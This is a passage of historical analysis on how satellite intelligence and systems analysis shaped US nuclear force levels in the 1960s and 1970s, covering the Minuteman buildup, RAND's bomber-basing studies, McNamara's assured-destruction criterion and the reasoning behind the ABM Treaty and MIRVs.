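The Air Force again dissented, although it had cut its own figure for 1961 by more than half. It argued that the Soviets might have adapted the new pads to fire the SS-6, and that a country with such an aggressive foreign policy probably had a substantial missile force. Adapting the pads was technically possible, but the inference from foreign policy was weak because Khrushchev was bluffing. Tim Naftali, a historian on the JFK Library's panel, said Khrushchev knew he was behind and feared the Americans would take advantage of it.

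The new evidence made the Soviets look weaker in some areas, but not in medium-range missiles. The September estimate confirmed that they had 250 to 300 launchers for these missiles, most of them within range of America's allies in Europe. Analysts also concluded that Moscow wanted more of these missiles than previously thought.

The correction became public four days after the September estimate, when the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had done much to promote the idea of a missile gap, reported in the *Washington Post* that the Soviets had well under 50 ICBMs. Khrushchev may also have learned of it more directly. John Prados, another historian on the panel, said that an Army officer working for the Joint Chiefs was spying for the Soviets and had access to the estimates. Khrushchev could no longer count on Americans believing in missiles he did not have. He could accept inferiority or build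 real ones, so exposing the bluff did not necessarily slow the arms race.

### Why the buildup went on

Some of the American decisions came too early for the new evidence to affect them.

| Date | Evidence about Soviet ICBMs | American missile programme |
|---|---|---|
| August–September 1960 | First Corona film | Army engineers invite bids for the first Minuteman silos |
| March 1961 | No confirmed site outside the test range | Construction begins, and Kennedy asks Congress for a larger missile programme |
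| May–June 1961 | Penkovsky's report, then the estimate of 50–100 launchers | Construction continues |
| September 1961 | Estimate of 10–25 launchers | McNamara proposes more Minutemen |
| August–December 1963 | 91 launchers by the middle of the year | Officials argue over 950, 1,200 or more Minutemen |

Kennedy sent Congress his revised defence plans on 28 March 1961. He wanted to speed up the Polaris submarines and expand the capacity to build Minutemen. The officer responsible for building the missile sites told a congressional committee that Kennedy had also dropped part of the existing programme (*Missile Hearings*, 1961). The agreed intelligence estimate was then still that of August 1960, in which Dulles had chosen a projection of 400 Soviet launchers by mid-1963. Fear of the missile gap could therefore have influenced Kennedy's first decisions, although Penkovsky and the satellites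 soon showed that the fear was mistaken.

It does not explain the later decisions as easily. In September 1961, after the CIA had begun to abandon the June figure, the Air Force wanted another 600 silo-based Minutemen in a single year's budget, and the Joint Chiefs wanted 300. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* proposed 100. Even 100 missiles would have outnumbered the whole Soviet ICBM force of mid-1963.

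One defence of the American buildup is that the missiles were meant for the Soviet force of the mid-1960s, which no satellite could photograph in 1961. The September estimate still stated that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers. It projected that they could add 100 or even 150 a year from about 1963, but gave no number for any later date. Prados compares the problem to a city's trains, where anyone can count the cars running today but nobody can know what transport officials will decide about replacing them in ten years. The Soviets did build hundreds of ICBMs later in the decade, as forecast, but they may have built many of them in response to the American buildup, so this growth does not prove that the buildup was a necessary precaution.

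Once construction had started, many people also had a stake in continuing. *Building Malmstrom's Minuteman Missile Fields in Central Montana, 1960-1963* (Hallsell 2021) describes how officials promoted the first 150 silos to the state's residents by predicting 3,600 jobs and $330 million in spending. The state's politicians mainly complained that too much of the work was going to outsiders, and they pressed the contractors to hire Montanans. This shows why cancelling the project would have been painful, but not why the country needed 1,000 silos instead of 600.

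The disputes of 1963 come closer to explaining that number. On 27 November, five days after Kennedy's assassination, McNamara rejected a Budget Bureau proposal for a smaller Minuteman force. *Memorandum from Keeny to Bundy* (Keeny, 1963) records that the participants agreed to leave the decision to President Johnson. The next month Kermit Gordon, the budget director, sent Johnson a table of the damage that Minuteman forces of different sizes would do. *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson* gives this main projection for mid-1969:

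| Minutemen | Soviet deaths | Soviet industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 115 million | 57% |
| 950 | 158 million | 82% |
| 1,200 | 164 million | 89% |
| 1,400 | 165 million | 90% |

The other American weapons would kill half of the Soviet population even without any Minutemen. Going from 950 Minutemen to 1,400 would raise deaths by only about 4 percent. By this measure, the case for the extra 450 missiles was very weak, though they could still have been useful for attacking Soviet missiles, a use the table does not measure. Gordon also told Johnson that Congress and the public might now accept a slower buildup if the president supported it strongly.

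So was another critic of the Pentagon's plan, in a note that appears in Foreign Relations of the United States. He decided not to press his argument further, partly because the immediate saving was small and partly because he did not want to give "Goldwaterism" a target. Senator Barry Goldwater, later the Republican candidate for president in 1964, favoured a stronger military. The critic suspected that Alain Enthoven, McNamara's chief systems analyst, would respond by changing "the rationale of the DOD figures without changing the figures". This was an opponent's guess, but it describes analysis that justifies a decision already made.

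Desmond Ball, in *Politics and Force Levels*, his history of Kennedy's missile programme, explains the figure of about 1,000 as a compromise among the White House, the Pentagon, the Air Force and Congress. If he is right, better intelligence could not automatically lower the number, because nobody had calculated it from the size of the Soviet force. But it could still have weakened the Air Force's bargaining position. The Air Force would surely have had a better case for its 600 missiles if the official estimate had still been 100 Soviet launchers and rising. The satellite photographs may therefore have limited the buildup, though it was still large.

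### Photographs as a list of targets

Satellite photographs that were good enough to count launchers also showed where they were. At the start of 1961, the Air Force could not reliably aim at Soviet ICBMs because nobody had confirmed their locations. By September, intelligence agencies had located several complexes and called them "highly vulnerable to attack".

Yur'ya's eight launchers stood in four pairs, unprotected against blast. Suppose an American missile had a 70 percent chance of reaching and destroying a pair. Four missiles, one for each pair, would destroy between five and six launchers on average, so the attacker could destroy more missiles than it fired. Firing a second missile at each pair would bring the total fired to eight and raise the average destroyed to a little over seven. American planners tried to deny the Soviets the same opportunity. Hallsell writes that they put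 the Minuteman silos at least 3.5 miles apart so that a ten-megaton explosion would not destroy two of them.

Accurate observation made counterforce more practical, especially while the Soviets had only a few exposed sites. It also gave the Soviets good reason to put their missiles in silos, build more of them or send them to sea. An American official could be right to see the photographs as reassuring evidence of a small Soviet force, and a Soviet official could also be right to see them as preparation for a first strike.

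Satellites were much less useful against mobile weapons, because a missile on a truck or submarine could be somewhere else before anyone had recovered and examined the film. Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, argue that the United States developed other ways to track Soviet submarines and mobile missiles, and had more success than most scholars recognise. This challenges the common assumption that a mobile force is easy to keep safe. It does not establish that an American first strike would have worked, since an attacker would have to find and destroy nearly all of the weapons at about the same time.

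### Counting without inspectors

Satellites that could locate launchers also made it possible to limit them. For years, inspection had been one of the main obstacles to arms control. The United States wanted proof that the Soviets were complying with any agreement, but the Soviets saw foreign inspectors as spies. Satellites let each country check the other without sending inspectors onto its territory.

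In May 1972 the two governments signed the first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT): the treaty limiting missile defences and a five-year Interim Agreement that stopped both sides from starting to build new fixed ICBM launchers and capped their submarine missiles. Neither agreement provided for inspectors on the other side's territory. Each country would instead check compliance using its "national technical means of verification", a phrase that covered satellites without naming them. Both governments had earlier treated overhead photography as espionage, but they now promised not to interfere with these systems or impede them through deliberate concealment.

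These rules made cheating on fixed launchers risky. A silo took many months to build, and a satellite could return several times in that period. Neither side had to trust the other's declarations or worry that a few weeks of cloud would hide a large new force. This removed a serious obstacle for cautious governments.

By 1972, American satellites had been photographing Soviet ICBM sites for more than a decade, but being able to count missiles had not made either government want a limit. Both sides built most of their ICBM force in that time. The governments also had to agree on which weapons to restrict, and they chose launchers partly because satellites could count them. A photograph of a closed silo could not show how many warheads were on the missile inside. The Interim Agreement did not limit warheads, and the number of Soviet strategic warheads nearly tripled between 1972 and 1980 even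 as the number of ICBM launchers fell.

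## Did systems analysis raise the number of weapons or cap it?

Satellites could show American officials how many missiles the Soviets had, but officials still had to decide how many the United States needed. In September 1961 the Air Force wanted 2,300 Minutemen in fixed silos by 1967, and McNamara proposed 900. He defended his figure with systems analysis, which helped him hold the number down. But two RAND analysts had used the same kind of reasoning in 1959 to argue for a larger missile force, and McNamara's own tables supported a reasonable case for some of the missiles he refused to buy.

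### From an objective to a number

Systems analysis starts with an objective and compares the cost of different ways to reach it, usually over several years. The analyst also has to model the attack, estimating how many bombers the enemy would destroy on the ground, how many of the rest would get past its defences, and how many targets they would hit. She then tests the alternatives against weaker and stronger enemies and works out the marginal return, which is how much each extra missile or dollar adds.

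Suppose there are 200 targets, and each missile has a 70 percent chance of destroying its target. The first 200 missiles destroy 140 targets on average. A second 200 destroy only 42 more, because many of them land on targets that are already gone. A third 200 destroy about 13, and a fourth about 4. The last few hundred missiles add little, but how many are enough depends on the share of targets officials want to destroy. Destroying 90 percent takes about 390 missiles, and destroying 99 percent takes about 780.

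The list of targets matters just as much. If the enemy builds 200 missile silos that are as easy to destroy as the original targets, and the official wants to destroy them too, he needs twice as many missiles.

### Where to keep the bombers

In the summer of 1951 RAND began to study how American bombers would fare under atomic attack, in answer to questions from the Air Force's headquarters staff. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) compared ways of basing the bomber force planned for 1956 to 1961. Most of the force would be B-47s, medium bombers that could attack a target 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refuelling. Their bases in the United States were at least 3,300 nautical miles from the main Soviet industrial targets. The Air Force had planned to move nearly all of the B-47s overseas once a war began, but Soviet bombers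 could reach overseas bases much more easily than bases in the United States.

The analysts considered three main alternatives. The bombers could operate from defended bases overseas, fly from bases in the United States and refuel in the air from tankers, or fly from bases in the United States and land overseas to refuel, spending only two or three hours at the bases closest to Soviet territory. Each system had to destroy the same set of Soviet industrial targets during a weak, moderate or strong Soviet attack on American bases, with about 30, 120 or 240 atomic bombs respectively. The table gives the results in that order.

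| Basing system | Three-year cost, $ billion | B-47s bought | B-47s bought to replace losses on the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuel on the ground overseas | 22.4 / 26.4 / 34.3 | 1,270 / 1,625 / 2,263 | 40 / 395 / 913 |
| Refuel in the air | 40.1 / 45.9 / 63.7 | 1,599 / 1,833 / 2,554 | 22 / 256 / 977 |
| Operate from overseas bases | 32.5 / 47.1 / 64.4 | 1,937 / 2,793 / 4,313 | 580 / 1,500 / 3,020 |

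Under the strong attack, the overseas system needed 4,313 B-47s and lost 3,020 on the ground, which left 1,293 for the campaign. Ground refuelling left slightly more, 1,350, for about half the money. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the overseas bases, because the analysts assumed that in the strong case the Soviets would strike twice for every American strike. But ground refuelling was also much cheaper under the weak attack.

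Air refuelling kept the bombers away from the Soviets but required a huge fleet of tankers. To reach targets 5,200 nautical miles away, a B-47 force with its tankers cost ten times as much as one that had to reach only 1,750. The analysts found that moving the operating bases farther back but keeping them overseas did worst of all, because the bombers still needed expensive help to reach their targets and were still exposed to atomic attack.

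Protecting bombers could be a better use of money than buying more of them. Wohlstetter and colleagues examined what would happen if the Air Force kept its overseas bases but spent more on radar, interceptors, blast protection and spreading out the aircraft on each base. The cost per bomber would rise 30 percent, but the cost per surviving bomber would fall 35 percent, which implies that the share surviving would double. On a fixed budget, the Air Force would start the war with 23 percent fewer bombers but have 54 percent more left after the attack.

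Spreading the Air Force's bombers over more bases would not protect them for long, because the Soviets could build another bomb for each new base. It was safer to fly the bombers away before an attack hit. The analysts estimated that in 1956 the United States could lose 75 to 85 percent of the medium bombers on its home bases to 120 Soviet bombs. If the crews had enough warning to fly the aircraft away, the losses would fall below 20 percent.

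RAND's recommendation went against the plan of the Air Force, which had paid for the work, and the Air Force then changed the plan. RAND finished this part of its work in 1953 and presented it widely, and by early 1954 the Air Force was switching some medium bombers to refuelling stops. This is good evidence that the analysis mattered, although the Air Force also had other reasons to change, because the Soviet stockpile was growing and it already meant to use overseas bases mainly as stops for its heavy bombers.

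The study also weakened one argument for buying more aircraft. Ground refuelling needed roughly the number of bombers already planned, while overseas basing could have required thousands of replacements. But Wohlstetter and his colleagues did not ask whether the United States needed to destroy so much of Soviet industry. They preferred ground refuelling because it would destroy the most for the money, so the Soviets would face a more dangerous American force at the same cost to the United States.

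### How a case for protection became a case for more

RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) recommended about fifty measures, including better radar warning, faster take-offs, spare airfields and shelters against missile attack. The programme would cost about 5 percent of planned spending on SAC and its defence, and the analysts found it worth the cost at every force size they studied. They took no position on whether the country needed more or fewer B-52s, its newest heavy bombers, and called matching the Soviets plane for plane irrelevant to deterrence.

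A government that accepted all this would have had little reason to compete in numbers of weapons. But the analysts also warned that unless defence plans changed drastically, the United States would lack an adequate basis for deterrence, and that a large unprotected force could even invite an attack. To avoid exaggerating, they generally assumed less Soviet capability than the intelligence estimates did. Those estimates were far too high for heavy bombers, so the danger was probably smaller than RAND believed, though still real.

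The remedies also went out of date. Flying the bombers away required warning, and a ballistic missile might give almost none. Wohlstetter and Hoffman had already concluded in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (1954) that SAC's defences for the 1950s, including those that analysts had only recommended, would be "entirely ineffective" against such a missile.

Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, took the argument to the public a year after the Gaither report. He disputed the common belief that peace was secure once both sides had nuclear weapons. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten obsolete bombers with hydrogen bombs could deter a country with 10,000 missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if each bomber had its own base and an extremely strong shelter, its chance of surviving would be about one in a million. This is plausible, because the attacker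 could fire 1,000 missiles at each bomber. If each missile had only a 1.4 percent chance of destroying it, the bomber's chance of surviving them all would be 0.986^1,000, or slightly less than one in a million.

Wohlstetter described six hurdles for a retaliatory force. It had to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive an attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences, and destroy targets that might have shelters. If each weapon had an 80 percent chance of clearing each of the last five hurdles, only about a third of the weapons would destroy their targets.

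This reasoning could support either protecting forces or building a bigger arsenal. Wohlstetter estimated that a missile costing perhaps $16 million might destroy a squadron of bombers costing half a billion dollars over five years. Even after he allowed for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker had a cost advantage of at least ten to one, so adding unprotected bombers was a losing strategy. He also calculated that five half-megaton weapons could kill half the people in a city of 900,000, but that good shelters could raise the number needed to about 60. An analyst who expected the Soviets to build such shelters would want twelve times as many weapons to get through.

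A year later, in *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959) argued for expansion and against "minimum deterrence", the view that a small force able to destroy some Soviet cities would be enough. They thought the prospect of 10 million dead might not restrain Soviet leaders who expected to lose 150 million in an American first strike. They also wanted the United States to be able to fight a nuclear war and limit the damage if deterrence failed, which required counterforce.

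Wohlstetter and Rowen wanted to shift effort from missiles and bombers towards communications, control and protection. But they also wanted the United States to build protected missiles faster and spend more on its strategic forces. They said the economy could absorb another $10 billion or even $20 billion of defence spending a year. They expected the Air Force, RAND's sponsor, to keep the leading role.

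The biggest change since 1956 was in the question being asked. RAND's analysts had then asked how to spend whatever budget the government chose, and recommended spending 5 percent on protection. In 1959 Wohlstetter and Rowen asked how large the budget should be, and they added war-fighting to the list of objectives. Their belief that the American force was vulnerable supported both answers.

The Soviets had only four ICBM launchers in mid-1961, so the alarm about the early 1960s was excessive. But Wohlstetter was right that a force's ability to survive an attack could matter more than its size. Deploying missiles in silos and on submarines could increase the number of weapons while making a first strike less tempting.

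### 900 Minutemen or 2,300?

McNamara told Kennedy in a September 1961 memorandum that he wanted enough forces to absorb a Soviet attack, strike back at bomber bases and missile sites, and still hold weapons in reserve that could destroy Soviet cities. He rejected minimum deterrence, partly because war might start by accident and partly because a force that could only destroy cities would do less to protect America's allies. He also rejected a force big enough to disarm the Soviets in a first strike. He thought this was almost certainly impossible, and that trying would be expensive and might provoke an arms race.

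He then compared his plan with what the Air Force and Navy had each asked for. The Air Force wanted 300 mobile Minutemen as well as its 2,300 fixed ones, where McNamara planned 100 and 900. The services' requests would add about $10 billion over five years to a programme costing $31 billion. McNamara wrote that the extra forces ran up against "strongly diminishing returns". His estimates for 1967 assume that the Soviets attack first:

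| Soviet targets | Median case: McNamara's force | Median case: services' force | Pessimistic case: McNamara's force | Pessimistic case: services' force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban industry | 79% | 79% | 68% | 68% |
| Bomber bases | 94% | 99% | 81% | 99% |
| Unprotected ICBM sites | 82% | 97% | 43% | 97% |
| Hardened ICBM sites | 7% | 25% | 1% | 5% |

The first row strongly supports McNamara, since a force costing nearly a third more destroyed no more Soviet industry. The other rows support him less. In the pessimistic case, the larger force destroyed more than twice the share of unprotected ICBM sites. In the median case, it destroyed more than three times the share of hardened ones, though most of those survived.

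Major Smith, who worked for General Maxwell Taylor, noticed the same weakness in October. He wrote in *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Gen. Taylor* that diminishing returns were less evident for military targets. He suspected that the city figures were identical only because the planners had held the Polaris submarines back from the first strikes.

Smith also thought McNamara might have set up a "straw man". The services had made ambitious opening bids because they expected to negotiate. By 11 September the Joint Chiefs had agreed to request 300 fixed Minutemen in the next year's budget, half of what the Air Force had asked for, but McNamara did not test that request in his analysis. His $10 billion figure therefore exaggerated the difference between his plan and what the military leaders were prepared to accept. Saying that he cut the Air Force from 2,300 missiles to 900 also exaggerates his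 restraint, because the Air Force probably never expected to get 2,300.

McNamara had a cheaper way to insure against a large Soviet buildup. He was expanding Minuteman production capacity to more than 60 missiles a month, and new silo-based missiles would take about 26 months to deploy. Satellites were now finding launch sites, and he was confident that intelligence would reveal a larger Soviet force in time for him to order more missiles. He could therefore wait for evidence before buying missiles against the worst case.

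### A rule for stopping

By November 1963 McNamara had a more definite test of how much was enough. Assured destruction now meant that, after a Soviet first strike, the United States could still kill 30 percent of the Soviet population, about 68 million people, and destroy 150 cities, 50 percent of Soviet industry, and the government and its military controls.

The table Gordon sent to President Johnson in December came from McNamara's own analysis and included a pessimistic case as well as the expected one.

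| Minutemen | Expected case: population killed | Expected case: industry destroyed | Pessimistic case: population killed | Pessimistic case: industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 57% | 17% | 30% |
| 950 | 69% | 82% | 29% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 87% | 30% | 51% |
| 1,200 | 71% | 89% | 32% | 53% |
| 1,400 | 72% | 90% | 33% | 54% |

Under a stopping rule, an official finds the smallest force that passes the test and buys no more. The number of Minutemen in that force depends on which case the official uses. In the expected case it is zero, because the bombers, submarines and other missiles can already kill half the population. In the pessimistic case it is 1,000, because 950 fall one percentage point short on population.

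There were good reasons to look at the pessimistic column, since a government that overestimates how many of its missiles will survive may discover its mistake only after deterrence has failed. But the pessimistic case required many things to go wrong together. A critic inside the government counted six unfavourable assumptions in the Pentagon's August version of the analysis, including ones about Soviet defences, the size of the Soviet force and the reliability of American missiles. Even if each had a 50 percent chance of being true, he reasoned, the chance of all six would be only 1 in 64. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, and they may not be. If American intelligence had underestimated Soviet engineering in general, several of the assumptions could be true at once. Pentagon planners later tested American forces against an even more formal version of this caution,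 the greater-than-expected threat.

Gordon used both columns to argue for fewer missiles. The expected column showed that the United States could do without Minutemen, and the pessimistic one showed that the 950 in the previous year's budget were almost enough. He proposed a slower schedule, with 750 in 1965 instead of McNamara's 800, 850 in 1966 instead of 950, and 950 in 1967 instead of 1,000. This would cut $571 million from the new spending authority in the 1965 budget.

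Gordon proposed only small cuts given the strength of his evidence. His plan would have reduced the total number of American strategic missiles and aircraft by at most about 4 percent and kept the goal of 1,200 Minutemen for 1969, which was 200 more than the requirement in the pessimistic column. As Gordon understood them, the arguments against deeper cuts were that the estimates were uncertain, that all the Joint Chiefs except the Air Force's had accepted McNamara's figures, and that Congress and the public might object to a budget with no further strategic buildup. The last two arguments concern what people would accept rather than how many missiles would destroy 30 percent of the Soviet population.

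### Did the threshold fit a number already chosen?

It is hard to see how anyone could have derived the 30 percent figure from evidence about Soviet leaders. Wohlstetter and Rowen had written in 1959 that "no exact line can be drawn". They thought 10 million deaths were definitely too few and 150 million more than enough, and McNamara's 68 million falls within that wide range.

Small changes to the threshold would have greatly changed the number of missiles required. A rough extension of the pattern in the pessimistic columns gives about 700 Minutemen if McNamara had required destroying 25 percent of the population and 45 percent of industry, and about 1,800 if he had required 35 and 55 percent. The difference is large because each additional missile added little destruction at these force levels.

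McNamara also kept the goal of 1,200 Minutemen despite changes in the analysis that should have affected it. In August 1963 the Pentagon calculated that in the pessimistic case 950 missiles would kill 25 percent of the Soviet population and destroy 45 percent of its industry, and that 1,200 would kill 30 percent and destroy 51 percent. The smallest force listed that met the standard of 30 and 50 percent was therefore 1,200. By November the estimates had improved and 1,000 was enough, but he still planned for 1,200.

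According to the critic of the August analysis, the planned total of American ICBMs and submarine missiles stayed near 2,000 from 1961 to 1963, even though McNamara's justification for them changed and the list of Soviet targets got shorter. In 1961 he justified the missiles mainly by the need to attack Soviet forces. In 1962 he put more weight on limiting damage to the United States, and in 1963 on assured destruction. The critic suspected that the total was the lowest the services would accept.

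This is fairly strong evidence that McNamara did not get his number from the criterion. He may have reached it through bargaining, as Kennedy had done before him, and then looked for the best justification. But a rule can still restrain an official who adopts it for convenience. Once McNamara had told two presidents that a certain level of destruction was enough, the Air Force had to explain why more was needed.

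Later events support this more charitable view. McNamara's goal of 1,200 Minutemen came down, and the force stopped at 1,000. By the end of 1972 the Soviet Union had almost 500 more ICBMs than the United States, but the American total had not risen since 1967. The cost of the Vietnam War also discouraged new missiles. The cap applied only to launchers, as the number of American strategic warheads rose by almost half in those five years. Still, it held while the Soviet Union overtook the United States, when a government would find it hardest to keep.

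### The case for aiming at missiles

Assured destruction could cap the number of weapons because the number of Soviet cities did not grow. McNamara's 1961 target list for 1967 had 200 aim points for cities and industry, and between 400 and 1,100 for hardened ICBM sites. A larger Soviet force could still raise the requirement for assured destruction, because it could destroy more American missiles before launch. Under counterforce, each new Soviet silo would also add a target. A cautious government could therefore keep to assured destruction more easily while its rival was building more weapons.

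Counterforce gave the Air Force a good reason to ask for more missiles, although the tables cannot show whether it asked for 2,300 for that reason. McNamara's own plan included Soviet missile sites among its objectives, and against hardened sites the returns from adding missiles had hardly begun to diminish. Someone who took that objective seriously could accept all his arithmetic and still prefer the larger force.

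The Pentagon's figures from August 1963 make the case for more missiles look even stronger. Under favourable assumptions about warning and shelters, 250 extra Minutemen would reduce American deaths in a nuclear war from 84.5 million to 81 million, at a cost of about $1 billion over five years. If the war happened, that would be less than $300 per life saved. With only a 1 percent chance of war, it would be less than $30,000 per expected life saved, which seems a bargain.

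But this calculation assumes that the Soviet force stays the same size. If Moscow responded with enough extra missiles to kill another 3.5 million Americans, the $1 billion would save no lives. The Pentagon's analysts expected a significant Soviet response to a very large American buildup. They calculated that even 1,950 Minutemen and $80 billion of defences could not keep American deaths below 30 million. But they judged the smaller increase, from 950 Minutemen to 1,200, worth the money for the deaths it would prevent.

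## Why did similar reasoning produce both multiple warheads and the treaty limiting missile defence?

The Pentagon's 1963 figures for lives saved by extra missiles held only if Moscow did not respond. In 1964 Glenn Kent, an Air Force brigadier general working for the Pentagon's research director, Harold Brown, led a study that included the Soviet response. It found that an attacker could usually cancel a defence for less than the defence had cost. This finding became an argument against defending American cities from Soviet missiles and for MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which allow one missile to carry several warheads and strike a separate target with each.

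### What it costs to cancel a defence

Kent's team compared five main ways of limiting damage: shelters, missile defence, bomber defence, attacks on Soviet missile sites, and hunting Soviet submarines. For any total budget, they moved money between the five until the last dollar spent on each saved the same number of people. They assumed the Soviets would aim their missiles where they would do the most harm, and would change their aim once they saw what the United States had defended.

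*A Summary Study of Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1964) examines whether the United States could keep a given share of its people alive "in the face of determined efforts of the Soviets". It uses a cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to cancel a dollar of the other side's spending. Kent divided American spending on defence by Soviet spending on attack, so a ratio above one favours the attacker.

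Suppose an attacker has 100 single-warhead missiles and, with no defence, they all get through. The defender buys 200 interceptors at $10 million each, and each has a 50 percent chance of stopping a warhead. Firing two at every warhead stops 75 of the 100. The attacker then buys 100 more missiles, also at $10 million each. The 200 interceptors now face 200 warheads and stop 100, so 100 get through, as many as before. The defender has spent $2 billion on interceptors and the attacker has offset them for $1 billion, a ratio of 2 to 1. If interceptors cost only $4 million each, the ratio would be 0.8 to 1 and the defender could afford to keep buying them.

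According to Kent's memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense* (2008), the United States would have had to spend $28 billion, including $12.8 billion on missile defence and $5.2 billion on civil defence, to keep 70 percent of Americans alive against a Soviet force costing $37 billion. The published ratios of US to Soviet spending were 0.8 for 70 percent survival, which favours the defender, and 1.7 for 90 percent. Kent recalls that his team then realised these figures were too favourable to the United States, and that the charts McNamara saw had ratios of about 2 to 1 and 6 to 1.

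His explanation for the change, that the published ratios relied on the official exchange rate between the rouble and the dollar, is doubtful. According to the study, the Pentagon priced Soviet weapons in dollars, as if American manufacturers had built them. The two sets of figures may instead measure different things. The published ratio of 0.8 seems to compare the two sides' total spending, since $28 billion divided by $37 billion is 0.76. Offsetting one more dollar of Soviet spending could cost much more, because a defender protects the easiest targets first.

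According to Kent, McNamara concluded that the United States would probably lose this race and should avoid it. Even if 70 percent of Americans survived, critics would point out that some 60 million had died. McNamara said he would prefer a treaty with the Soviet Union to limit nationwide defences, which might then make it possible to limit offensive weapons.

If Kent remembered this correctly, it is a good example of analysis changing policy. The Pentagon had ordered the study to decide how to divide money among damage-limiting programmes, and the results gave it a reason not to buy most of them. But Kent also claims that damage limiting disappeared from McNamara's list of objectives in 1964. McNamara's memorandum of the following year, *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965), says that the 1964 version had named damage limiting as one of two basic objectives.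 McNamara had kept it as an objective, though he ranked it below assured destruction.

The United States also held back on missile defence for reasons other than the ratio. Eisenhower had refused to deploy an earlier system, Nike-Zeus, because his advisers wanted to test it first. McNamara later noted that if the Army had built Nike-Zeus, at an estimated $13 to $14 billion, most of it would have needed replacing almost before it was ready.

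### The argument in Austin

By late 1966 the Soviets were building a missile defence around Moscow, Congress had voted $168 million to prepare for an American one, and the Joint Chiefs wanted to begin deploying Nike-X, the successor to Nike-Zeus. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara considered a $10 billion defence with extra protection for 25 cities and a $20 billion defence with extra protection for 50. His staff estimated American deaths in 1976, in millions:

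| American programme | Soviets strike first | United States strikes first |
|---|---|---|
| No new defence | 100 | 80 |
| 25 cities, no Soviet response | 15 | 15 |
| 50 cities, no Soviet response | 10 | 5 |
| 25 cities, Soviet response | 90 | 75 |
| 50 cities, Soviet response | 75 | 70 |

The last column shows why McNamara expected the Soviets to respond. A Soviet planner worried about an American first strike would see the deaths he could inflict in return fall from 80 million to 15 million or fewer. To restore his deterrent, he could order 200 mobile missiles if the United States built the smaller defence, or 650 if it built the larger one.

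McNamara made this case to President Johnson on 6 December 1966. According to the *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas* (1966), he said it was "inconceivable" that the Soviets would not react, and that each side would eventually spend $30 to $40 billion and end up no better off. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, replied that nobody could confidently predict the Soviet response, that any response would divert Soviet resources, and that Nike-X might save 30 to 50 million lives.

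McNamara's own figures gave Wheeler some support. Even after the Soviet response, the larger defence would reduce deaths from a Soviet first strike by 25 million. McNamara nevertheless wrote that the damage "would not be reduced in any meaningful sense". The cost-exchange ratio was also less clear than he implied, because it depended on how many Americans the Soviets thought they had to be able to kill. If 22 million was enough, they could offset $4 of American defence for $1. At 44 million the two sides would spend the same, and at 66 million the Soviets would have to spend $1.67 for each American dollar. McNamara said in Austin that they would want to be able to kill about 80 million, and the pattern suggests that at that level the Soviets would have to spend more than the United States.

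In another 1966 memorandum to Johnson, on the whole strategic force, McNamara put the cost of the Soviet response at about $10 billion or $20 billion, roughly the same as the defences. He also expected American defences to cost 50 to 100 percent more than estimated, which would make them 1.5 to 2 times as expensive as the Soviet response. So his case required the Soviets to care enough about their deterrent to pay for the response, but not to have a large cost advantage. According to both an Air Force study and an intelligence estimate that he cited, the Soviets would have to respond.

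Johnson kept asking for a middle course. In January 1967 he told Congress that he would continue developing Nike-X, take no action yet to deploy it, and seek talks with the Soviets. That September McNamara announced a light defence against China. The usual explanation, described in Brookings (2016), is that a defence against China served American interests in Asia, while one against the more sophisticated Soviets was too difficult. The Austin notes suggest that domestic politics also mattered. McNamara had warned Johnson that refusing to protect Americans while the Soviets were protecting their own people would be very hard politically, and he offered a limited system as a fallback.

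### From Glassboro to the treaty

Between those two announcements, on 25 June 1967, McNamara argued to the Soviet premier, Kosygin, that missile defences would push both countries to build more offensive missiles. They were at lunch during the summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. The National Security Archive describes Kosygin as "bemused". His reaction is understandable, since he had said publicly in London that February that defensive systems save lives and do not cause arms races. McNamara was also asking him to give up a defence already under construction, at a time when the United States had far more missiles.

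The ABM Treaty of 1972 adopted the limit McNamara had wanted. It allowed each country two sites, one near its capital and one near an ICBM field, with at most 100 interceptors at each. The two governments reduced this to one site in 1974. Such a small defence could not protect a country from thousands of warheads, so neither side needed more missiles to overcome it. In the treaty's preamble, the two governments said that limiting missile defences would help to curb the race in offensive arms.

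This is close to McNamara's reasoning of 1966, but the similarity does not prove that his reasoning produced the treaty. By 1972 the American programme also faced technical doubts, high costs and opposition in Congress. The United States finished its one site, in North Dakota, in 1975 and shut it down within months, which suggests that it gave up little by signing the treaty.

### The same ratio as a reason to build

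Later in the Austin meeting, the discussion turned to a new ICBM. General McConnell, the Air Force chief, said that spending $2.5 million on offence could force the Soviets to spend $80 million on defence. McNamara answered that he had been making the same point about the ABM.

If offence is cheaper than defence, a government should not try to defend its cities, but it has good reason to spend on getting through the other side's defences. The Pentagon calculated in 1965 that chaff, material that confuses a defender's radar, could defeat a Soviet area defence for less than a tenth of what that defence would cost. MIRVs use the same advantage. Once a missile's three warheads separate, an interceptor can destroy only one of them, so a defence against 100 such missiles has to stop 300 warheads.

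McNamara expected the Soviets to respond to an American defence by expanding their offensive force, as the United States was already doing in response to a Soviet defence. He admitted this in Austin, telling the Joint Chiefs that "we have over-reacted". The Soviet defences, he said, had not saved any Soviet lives. In May 1969, the government paper *Discussion of U.S. Intelligence Needs on Soviet Ballistic Missile Defense (BMD)* still called those defences a primary influence on the size and nature of American offensive forces.

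When McNamara assessed Nike-X, which would have been a real defence, he considered how the Soviets would probably respond to it. But he justified MIRVs partly by a Soviet defence that did not exist and that he did not expect.

### Planning for a threat nobody expected

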